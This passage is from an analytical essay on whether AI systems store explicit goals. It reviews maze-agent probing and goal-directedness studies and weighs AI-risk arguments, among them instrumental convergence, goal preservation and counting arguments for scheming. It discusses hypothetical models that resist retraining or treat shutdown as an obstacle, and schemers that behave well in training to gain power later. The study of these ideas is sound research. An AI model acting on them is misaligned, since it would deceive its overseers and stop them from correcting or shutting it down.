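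Most of this evidence comes from one network in one kind of maze. The researchers picked the channels by eye and tuned the size of the edits by hand. The behavior at the forks was mostly similar in more than a dozen related networks.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues studied the GPT-OSS-20B maze agent, which gets its goal from a prompt. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to narrow corridors. The researchers tested 30 combinations of size and wall density, with ten mazes per combination and ten runs per maze, for a total of 3,000 runs. They compared each move with the best moves found by a search algorithm.

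The agent's pull toward useless keys is easier to judge beside the mazes where it needed the key or where there was none.

| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always override this association. If they are right, the model acquired a small goal in training that neither the prompt nor the researchers asked for. The behavior resembles that of the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, though that agent had learned from scratch in one game.

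The pull toward keys is probably real, but the numbers need some care. In the mazes with no door, 75% of the agent's wrong moves went toward the key, but some would have done so by chance because a maze offers few directions for a wrong move. The 67.3% is well above half, but half is the right comparison only if the agent has no preference between the two paths when neither has a key. The difference between 71.4% and 75.5% could be luck, with about 100 runs of each kind. The experiment shows a bias toward keys but leaves open whether the agent would work to get one, because no obstacle stood between the agent and the useless key.

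### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before and just after it reasoned about a move. They trained probes to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall, or open floor, or lay outside the maze. A small neural network probe was right for about 70% of squares. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% on the mazes where the neural network did best, which suggests that the model encodes the maze in a fairly complicated way.

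The decoded maps were blurry. The probe found the goal square in 83–99% of cases, but it also marked neighboring squares as the goal. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes. The probe was less accurate for walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had chosen a move and no longer needed the map.

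Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its own imprecise map of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. The test helps separate skill from goals, but some wrong moves will match the map by luck, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good. The decoded map was also a worse guide to the agent's moves overall, with 82.5% of moves right on the map and about 87% right in the real maze. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the maps explained more of the moves than the real maze did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

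Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activity after reasoning and 41.5% from activity before reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activity before reasoning gave better predictions for five moves in a row, but the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1%, although a probe could beat that just by learning that agents tend to keep walking in the same direction. These results are some evidence of a plan, but the evidence weakens quickly after the next few moves.

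None of these probes revealed a place to edit the goal. When the researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choice of move changed only if they replaced all layers at once, and only at the words that describe the maze or just before the answer. Replacing all the activity at the words that describe the maze is close to giving the model a different maze to read. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The maze network was therefore much easier to redirect by changing its internal activity than the language model was, even though researchers could read the goal's rough position from the activity of both.

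The study covers one fairly small model in one kind of puzzle. The researchers also tried hiding parts of the maze until the agent came near. In these mazes, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends, and so did the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lacked skill or goal-directedness, so they left the partly hidden mazes out of the study.

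### Skill and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take on the same difficulty by measuring skill separately. They use "goal-directedness" in a narrower sense than persistence and plasticity. For them, it is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. If R is the score on a task, then

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

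where π is the model's policy, π₀ moves at random, and π* is the best policy available to a system with the model's abilities. A model that uses its abilities to the full scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Random choices give 15 centimeters on average, and always choosing the two tallest blocks gives 17. The model measures blocks with some error, so say its measuring skill should get it to 16.8. If it actually averages 16.1, it has gained 1.1 of the 1.8 centimeters it should gain over random choice, for a score of about 0.61.

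To estimate the 16.8 figure, the researchers first had the model only measure blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the same method for tasks that involved planning two equal towers and building them. In those tasks, the program sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or added a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

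In tests of eight models in March and April 2025, most did not score 1 on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, did not do so, and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

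All eight models are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, but it assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks, and it needs tasks that divide neatly into parts. The researchers also excluded reasoning models because those models kept making up the program's replies.

A model with a low score, such as 0.6, may be making a half-hearted effort toward the goal in the prompt, or a full effort toward a slightly different goal, such as building a decent tower in few steps. Everitt and colleagues measure only directedness toward the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish on time, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

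But the formula works for any outcome that researchers can score, including an unintended one. Suppose that picking up the key counts as success in the maze with a key and no door. The agent can fetch a key, because it did so every time a door required it. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, so its score toward keys is at most 0.17, and lower if random moves would sometimes land on the key. Its score toward the goal square is about 0.99, so the agent was drawn to keys in that maze, but much more weakly than to the goal square.

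### Which objections matter

CoinRun shows a limit to Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about objective measurement. The agent's aim might be to go right, to reach the end of the level, or something else that nobody has thought to test, but every description that fits its behavior leaves out the coin. Researchers can therefore be confident that the agent isn't doing what its reward was meant to teach it, even if they never find the one correct description of its aim.

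The objection is stronger when the builders' intention is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure to pursue the intended goal only if the builders wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training settled that.

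Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks. Different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe that works on some networks may fail on others. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights alone which task a network had learned, and it did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the result may be due to the type of classifier they used. The tasks were also simple sorting problems, with no outcome to steer toward.

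This is a serious problem for building a general goal detector that can be run on new networks. It matters less for the maze results, because Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese channels in one network and then changed them to see what happened. It casts more doubt on interpreting the language model's map as the agent's "beliefs", because the probe could only output one of the five labels the researchers gave it, and the experiments that changed the activity mostly failed.

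A related objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. The cheese channels might likewise track a visual feature that happens to belong to cheese in this game. This possibility wouldn't change any prediction about these mazes, but it would matter in a maze with another yellow object.

Of the four studies, the one by Everitt and colleagues is the most open to objection. They suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. But all the tasks used blocks, and Rajcic and Søgaard would say that the order reflects the researchers' choice of what counts as a good tower. This objection does not undermine the narrower finding that models measure less carefully when measuring is only a step in a larger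 job.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention research on mice that fits the evidence from networks well. It found brain cells that track a mouse's progress through a task, whatever the goal is. From this they infer that an animal may not need to represent a goal to reach it. If they are right, there is good reason to expect that a search for a stored goal will sometimes find nothing in a system that still steers well towards its goal.

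Rajcic and Søgaard's last objection is about settings with several agents. When two mice compete for the same cheese, one mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations behind measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness soon become unmanageable. All the experiments above tested a single agent, so their conclusions stand but may not carry over to groups. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents in realistic simulations instead, and concede that it is hard to know how well a simulation matches real use.

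## Which arguments for AI risk need a stored goal

People who worry about AI often talk about "the AI's utility function" as if it were stored in the system where someone could read it. Researchers found nothing like that in the game-playing networks or the maze agents, which counts against any argument for AI risk that depends on a stored utility function. Other arguments don't need this claim, and including it only makes them easier to criticize.

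### Omohundro's chess robot

Much of this picture goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless people explicitly counteract them. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he says that a chess-playing robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its builders design it very carefully.

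At the start of the talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether people build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He allows that the builders may leave the goal "buried, encoded in an algorithm", much as program B in the corridor has its destination spread over a table.

He gets from there to a stored utility function partly through the expected utility theorem. As he states it, an agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. His example of an exploitable agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $200, a full circle costs $600 and ends where it began. No utility function U fits these preferences, because it would need

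U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis)

which makes Memphis better than itself.

But the theorem is only about behavior. Suppose another traveler carries a note with instructions to go from Chicago to New York, go from New York to Memphis, and stay in Memphis. She never travels in circles. She behaves as if she gave Memphis a utility of 3, New York 2 and Chicago 1, although the note contains no numbers.

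The rest of the argument concerns systems that can rewrite themselves. Such a system can predict that its later versions will make further changes, so it has a reason to state its present goals clearly so that those changes serve them. Omohundro says that "the utility function is critical to have explicitly represented" only after making this point. He expects self-improving systems to build a stored utility function, but he doesn't assume that trained networks start with one. Defenders who cite him for the claim that today's networks contain utility functions leave out his premise that the systems can rewrite themselves.

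### Bostrom's final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar arguments to a much wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a blog commentary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the book never seems to define "final goal". The commentator takes it to mean a goal served by everything else the agent does. On this reading, Bostrom supposes it is possible for programmers to give a superintelligent AI final goals that are stable and overwhelming.

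Bostrom had set out the main theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He explains the orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, so that each point is a possible agent. The graph covers the range of systems that could exist and doesn't show how any of them works inside, though it is easy to misread it as showing a mind with separate parts for its goal and its intelligence. For every corridor length and destination, someone can write a table like program B. Length and destination vary freely across these tables, though none of them has a separate place for the destination.

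Bostrom also allows for a highly intelligent system with "no clear functional analogues" to human beliefs and desires. He says the thesis would still hold if people could build such a system to pursue any given goal. He is less careful when he lists reasons why an agent might change its goals. One is that part of its utility function may take more resources to store than it is worth, so the agent "may trash that part". An agent can do this only if its utility function has parts it can find and delete.

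### Wanting as behavior

Nate Soares argues that most of the difficulty of AI alignment lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and he has said that he doesn't assume a goal slot. Some readers took him to mean that every practical AI will have a goal slot and that the hard part is filling it correctly. He replied that he expects the first powerful minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the mind pursues. He thinks building an AI with anything close to a stable goal slot would take an understanding of minds that people probably won't gain just by trying to build one.

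Soares therefore defines wanting by behavior. In his November 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps bringing the outcome about despite obstacles, which is very close to goal-directedness. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares and Yudkowsky use the same definition in *Learning to Want*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where an AI that wants things is one that "will behave as though it wants things", whether or not it has feelings.

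*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, turning on the heater at 70°F and the air conditioner at 74°F. The thermostat keeps the house in that range without any number for the current temperature. The example is less helpful than it looks, because the thermostat does store its target. The positions of the two switches set the range, and if the owner can slide them, they meet all three conditions for a goal module.

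The other example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes back for the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that this happened forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds.

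Behavior that looks goal-directed but comes from brittle rules is called "sphex-ish", after the Sphex wasp. Carlsmith thinks messy goal-directedness is closely related to this. He expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to stay sphex-ish to a degree, because rules of thumb often work better than explicit reasoning when time and computing power are limited. For example, a bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency.

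Carlsmith doesn't find messiness reassuring, since humans are messy too. But he names "over-anchoring" on expected utility maximizers as one of his top candidates for how the whole alignment discussion might be substantially misguided. He thinks people should ask whether a network's behavior outside training will point in any coherent direction before they ask which goal it has.

### Unintended aims, resources and self-protection

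Goal misgeneralization can occur without a goal module, because it requires only two policies that score equally well in training but steer toward different outcomes elsewhere, as with the agent that ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues and Soares both compare this with evolution, and Soares adds that the invention of birth control revealed the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what humans pursue.

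Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each of the drives Omohundro had earlier proposed to a single sentence. One is, roughly, that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to file them.

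Omohundro's sentence describes what would serve the goal. To predict what a system will do, we also have to assume that its behavior responds to what would help. Program A has a goal module but never seeks resources, because it only compares cell numbers and moves left or right. A network without a module might seek them if it had learned to find new means to the outcomes it steers toward. So the argument depends on a system's ability to find new means and doesn't require a stored goal.

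Whether the self-preservation argument applies also depends on how far ahead the system steers. Bostrom applies it to goals that extend some way into the future. An airline assistant that steers only toward a cheerful end to the current conversation gains little from still running tomorrow.

### Protecting a goal

An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. This argument seems to need a goal module more than the others do, because it is hard to see how a system could protect a goal that isn't stored anywhere.

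A goal module is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to resist changes to its goal. If a programmer changes agent A's stored 5 to a 2, A walks to cell 2 without resisting, because it can't predict what the edit will do. An agent without a module can resist retraining if it can predict that retraining will stop it from pursuing an outcome it now steers toward. It doesn't need to know which of its weights are responsible, because it can protect all of them.

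The argument is still weaker for a messy system, because it may be unable to tell which changes would affect its aims. It might resist harmless updates or accept important ones. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are, and a messy network could be in the same position.

Some related arguments do require something stored. Omohundro warns about wireheading, named after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centers pressed a button and refused food. A chess robot whose utility function is to maximize its register of games won can increase the register without playing. A network with no such register can't fail in exactly this way, though it might still tamper with scores that its trainers keep outside it.

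### Counting schemers

Training scores a model over a limited stretch of activity, called an episode. A schemer cares about what happens after the episode, and behaves well in training as part of its plan to gain power. Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument for expecting schemers runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, because good behavior in training helps it gain power to use later.
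3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers that get high reward.
4. Other things equal, training should therefore select a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more compelling. Its only claim is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

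At step 2, the argument needs goals to vary independently of competence. A planner with a goal slot would satisfy this automatically, because its skills stay the same when the goal changes. Carlsmith himself gives a reason to doubt this independence, using an example of two applicants for a factory farm job. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages, while Fred loves the work. Even if they are equally intelligent and fit, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will hinder him.

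We can put this in numbers. Let n(g) be the number of possible networks that pursue goal g and get high reward. Then

schemers / non-schemers = Σ n(g) over schemers' goals / Σ n(g) over other goals

If competence doesn't depend on the goal, then n(g), the number of working networks with goal g, is the same for every goal, and the ratio of schemers to non-schemers depends only on how many goals each group has. For example, with 1,000 schemers' goals and 10 others, schemers outnumber non-schemers 100 to 1. But if hidden motives interfere with skill so much that each schemer's goal has only a thousandth as many working networks, non-schemers outnumber schemers 10 to 1. A goal module would rule out this kind of interference, but a network without one might avoid it too.

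### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope attack the step from "there are more" to "training will probably select" by applying it to overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new examples. A network that generalizes has to answer new examples correctly, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them, so there are more ways to overfit. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

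Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from problems to answers. Of these, 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), or about 10^430,096,561, fit the training data perfectly. The fraction of those that get even half the new problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute. But real networks learn to add. Larger networks can represent more functions that overfit, yet wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones.

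Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. The probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are divided up. For example, if every orientation in which a die could come to rest were equally likely, dice would almost always end up balanced on a corner.

One way for defenders to escape the parody requires something like a stored goal. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain others. If a goal stored in a slot caused the behavior, people could spread their probability evenly over goals but not over behaviors, and the parody would no longer match the argument. This is why Belrose and Pope go on to argue against goal realism and goal slots.

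### Counting programs instead of functions

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger answers the parody without assuming a goal slot. He says people should count programs rather than functions. If some data points lie on a line, only one linear function fits them, while a huge number of other functions memorize them and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many different programs compute that linear function.

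Suppose all programs are L bits long and can fill unused bits with anything. If the line takes K bits to describe, it has 2^(L−K) programs. Memorizing the data takes D bits, and the arbitrary behavior elsewhere takes another m bits. There are then 2^m memorizing functions, but each has only 2^(L−D−m) programs, for a total of

2^m · 2^(L−D−m) = 2^(L−D)

The freedom to do anything elsewhere doesn't change the total number of programs, because each extra free bit doubles the number of functions and halves the number of programs for each. The count favors the line whenever K is smaller than D, which it is for a long list of points. So by this count, networks should generalize.

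Steven Byrnes applies the same reasoning to goals. The list "The goal is AARDVARK", "The goal is ABACUS", and so on is much longer than the list containing only "The goal is HELPFULNESS". Equivalently, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops after "The goal is" could take its goal from whatever bits come next. In the notation above, schemers outnumber helpful systems if the extra machinery for scheming takes fewer bits than a description of helpfulness.

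Byrnes's illustration has a literal goal slot. The slot makes the counting easy, but using one means assuming that the machinery works equally well whatever bits fill it, which is the doubtful assumption in step 2. We also don't know how many bits either side needs. Helpfulness would take many bits to describe from scratch, but perhaps far fewer in a network that already represents the concept because it learned from human writing.

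Belrose objected that training adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger said he would gladly count weight settings instead, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. Byrnes concedes that deception takes extra computation, though he thinks this might be very weak evidence against it. He also agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming isn't a real possibility for other reasons, as with agents like those in CoinRun, which are nowhere near able to scheme.

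A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting possibilities adds once people weight them. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is still wrong, but a guess near 0.6 is very likely to be close. So the argument depends on the weights, as it did in the dispute over CoinRun.

### Which space to count in

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if two points are picked at random on the circumference, 1/2 if a point is picked at random along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random anywhere in the circle. The post compares talk of "the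 space of goals" to a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

One commenter replied by imagining AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, with random bits in its "value-function slot". He thinks any particular strange goal would be extremely unlikely to result, and that friendly goals are similarly rare. He then gave a version of the argument that doesn't need a slot, in which an enormous network is assigned random weights. He guessed that only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent results would be friendly.

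The writer answered that the same reasoning would make legs nearly impossible. Most sets of DNA that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce a blob without legs, but evolution has often produced animals with legs. The selection process matters more than the proportions. The writer still thinks counting arguments give some evidence, though less the further they are from how training works. That seems a better conclusion than Belrose and Pope's "no evidence", since a count can at least show how strongly the selection process must favor an outcome to produce it.

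### Swapping one goal for another

The counting argument is about what kind of model training ends up producing, while another argument describes how training might produce it. Suppose a model already plans well, and a tiny adjustment to its weights gives it a long-term goal. The model realizes that high scores will help it survive until it can act on that goal, so it tries harder. Its scores rise at once, and training keeps the adjustment.

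A single edit could turn a model into a schemer if the model stores its goal in one place, as program A does. Carlsmith doubts that this would work in a messy system, where becoming a schemer might take broad changes to the model's heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention.

Program B shows why this matters when training moves in small steps. Suppose training now rewards B for stopping in cell 2 instead of cell 5. Changing the entry for cell 2 to "stay" helps immediately, because B then stops there if it starts in cell 1 or 2. But changing the entry for cell 4 to "left" first doesn't help, because the entry for cell 3 sends B back to cell 4. Training can redirect a messy system, but only through a series of small changes that increase reward along the way. If a model already scores well, becoming a schemer brings little extra reward, so there may be no such series.

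The five arguments compare as follows.

| Argument | What it assumes about the system | Does it need a goal module? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | It behaves as intended in training but steers toward something else in new situations | No |
| Instrumental convergence | It finds new means to the outcomes it steers toward, and steers far enough ahead | No |
| Goal preservation | It can predict how changes to itself would affect what it brings about | No, though a module would make it clearer what to protect |
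| Counting argument for scheming | It would do about as well in training with any long-term goal | Not strictly, but a module would guarantee this |
| Swapping goals by a small change | A slight change to its weights can redirect all its skills at once | Yes, or something very close to one |

### Will capable systems end up with a clean goal?

Some defenders predict that AI systems will eventually develop a clean goal. Their claims about misgeneralization or instrumental convergence could be right even if this prediction is wrong. Soares expects a fully superintelligent AI to have "ironed out" its inconsistencies and to behave as if it has one particular goal. He also guesses, less firmly, that its goal and skills will be cleanly separate, but says that by then it won't let anyone change the goal.

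One reader asked why greater intelligence should clarify goals, given that humans stay uncertain about theirs. Another commenter defended Soares with the example of an AI that wants watery stuff and discovers that water can be ordinary or heavy. If one part of the AI favors ordinary water and another favors heavy water, they waste resources undoing each other's work. One part may win, or the two may reach a compromise, such as 90% heavy water. This is a reasonable argument that the AI's behavior will become more consistent, but it doesn't show that the AI will store the compromise in one place.

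In *The Road to Wanting*, Soares and Yudkowsky give a more direct reason to expect separation. A driver who has memorized a list of turns can make only one trip, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan new ones. They expect the same advantage to gradually push minds from memorized policies toward a world model and a planner that evaluates outcomes. The example is persuasive about the map but less so about a fixed goal, because a taxi driver with an excellent map still gets a new destination from every passenger.

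John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, accepts that the parody refutes a common version of the counting argument. He thinks networks generalize because they find compact solutions, and that a better version of the argument predicts they will develop general-purpose search for the same reason. Such search can take in a description of a problem and solve it. Belrose called this confused and asked for a rigorous definition of search, which Wentworth admitted nobody has yet. Wentworth also doubts that such search is compact in current types of network, and expects most of the danger to come from other types. But he makes a good point against Belrose and Pope's claim that keeping goals separate is inefficient. Evolution shaped whole organisms at once, and they still turned out very modular.

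The evidence from networks so far doesn't favor Soares's forecast, since researchers found it easier to redirect a small maze network by intervening on its internals than to do the same with the much larger GPT-OSS-20B. But this is weak evidence about the systems Soares has in mind, because the researchers used different methods on the two networks and neither network was improving itself.

### Long tasks and the kind of wanting that matters

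Soares also argues that being able to complete long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are "more-or-less the same fact", because the world is full of surprises and a system can reach a distant target only if it keeps correcting course. He also claims, with what he calls "even less argument", that the target need not be the one people trained the system on or asked for. On this argument, the system would treat people's attempts to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

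Paul Christiano objects that solving long tasks doesn't require the kind of wanting that risk arguments need. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X itself. People can test this by asking the same question about Y. If the system answers equally well, they can control what it pursues by changing the question. He says arguments for AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He accuses Soares of switching between two meanings of "want", one in which any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it by definition, and another in which a system that wants something will undermine safety measures to get it.

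Some replies drew on an earlier argument by Soares that nobody can write out a complete plan for a complicated project in advance. If a project involves 20 experiments with three possible results each, a full plan has to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. So the reasoner does have to keep running as the results come in, but people could still ask it for the next step after each result.

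AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how this might work over a six-month project. A human rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help the project. The AI might then learn to choose actions that look good to the rater, without wanting the long-term outcome. Greenblatt compared it to an employee who thinks only about short-term tasks under a manager who cares about the long term. Another commenter replied that companies still depend on wanting, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. But an employee who wants to please the boss will usually drop a project when the boss cancels it.

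AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Soares on the definition and with much of what Christiano said about risk. He holds that an agent following a prompt does want things, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. He thinks the situation is fairly safe if people can read the agent's reasoning and set its goals, but he worries that more reinforcement learning will make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the system is doing. Greenblatt also said that the reassuring property could disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

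Christiano is right that Soares's definition doesn't imply danger by itself. A navigation program that routes around every closed road meets the definition, and the driver can still change the destination. The argument for danger also needs the claim that the system will pursue something people didn't choose, which is the claim Soares supports least. But Christiano doesn't say that long-task systems are safe. He thinks a system trained to get high reward in many different situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it.

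Soares expects trouble to grow with the ability to do long tasks, while Christiano ties it more closely to training on reward. Researchers could test these predictions by training two agents to be equally good at long tasks, one using hourly ratings of its steps and the other using final results. They could then cancel or replace the task halfway through. If both agents kept working toward the old target, that would support Soares's view. If only the agent trained on final results did so, that would suggest that the training method matters more than task length.

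## Knowing and caring in a system without a goal module

Soares and Christiano disagreed about whether a capable system will pursue something that people didn't choose. A related dispute is about whether an AI that can say what its users want will act on it. People argued about this long before chatbots could answer questions about what people want, and both sides relied on assumptions about whether an AI keeps its goals in a separate place.

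### The nanny and the dopamine drip

In one old scenario, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought this made no sense. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else, so it would never become powerful enough to put anyone on a drip. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that a machine could understand what its programmers meant without caring about it.

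Loosemore (2014) then made a fuller case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, arguing that such scenarios assume one rigid kind of machine, which he calls a Canonical Logical AI. It describes the world in symbols with clear meanings, reasons about them by rules, and has a "motivation and goal management" system. That system holds goal statements and a utility function, so it is effectively a goal module.

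According to Loosemore, people who describe these machines also assume that the machines never second-guess their conclusions, even when their programmers protest. But a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. It would know that it makes mistakes, yet act as if it couldn't. Loosemore thinks no intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction, and he expects the machine to rewrite itself to take more context into account.

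His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. Motivation would be distributed in the same way, so one badly worded goal could not determine the system's behavior. He notes that nobody has built a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, whereas about seven billion people already have general intelligence that works by swarm relaxation.

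The seven billion people are awkward examples for him because they include the car salesman who puts his commission ahead of the safety he knows the couple want.

The contradiction also disappears once we separate a prediction from a target. Suppose a driver enters Springfield, Missouri, into a navigation program, and the program correctly predicts that he meant Springfield, Illinois. If the route search reads only the destination field, the directions still lead to Missouri. The destination field sets the target and makes no claim that could be wrong. Even if the program had low confidence in all its own reasoning, it would still give directions to Missouri unless someone connected the prediction to the search.

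According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. He expects it to carry on anyway because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

Loosemore's paper also recounts an argument between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent AI whose goal came from a network trained to recognize smiling faces, and suggested it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. It probably could, but in Yudkowsky's machine a separate recognizer sets the goal, and the intelligence is in other parts of the system. Hibbard's objection would be stronger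 against a system in which the same network recognizes faces and plans.

Yudkowsky warned that a goal such as maximizing the programmers' satisfaction with the code might lead a machine to rewire their brains. Loosemore replied that a machine required to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right about a rule requiring the machine to ask first, but Yudkowsky's example was a quantity to maximize, and rewiring the programmers' brains is one way to increase it. A requirement to ask should therefore limit what the machine may do, instead of being another quantity for it to maximize.

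Loosemore usefully suggests that if a system's understanding and motivation use the same machinery, its understanding may well influence what it pursues. But this is only a prediction about how a particular kind of system will behave, and he treats it as a reason to dismiss the danger.

### The genie and its seed

Bensinger argued that superintelligence guarantees that the machine's picture of the world includes our values, but not that the machine aims at them. This doesn't depend on the machine having a goal module, since it is equally true of the salesman.

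He also argued that programmers write an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed, before it is clever enough to understand human values. They could tell it to become friendly once it understands friendliness, but they would have to write that instruction in code, and nobody yet knows how to define friendliness precisely. By the time the machine could explain their mistake, it would have no reason to fix it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes Bensinger as saying that the programmers' "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis" of what the grown machine does.

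The timing argument relies on something like a goal module. Bensinger writes of "the seed's utility function", which stays the same as the machine becomes more capable. Without that assumption, later learning might change what the machine pursues, for better or worse.

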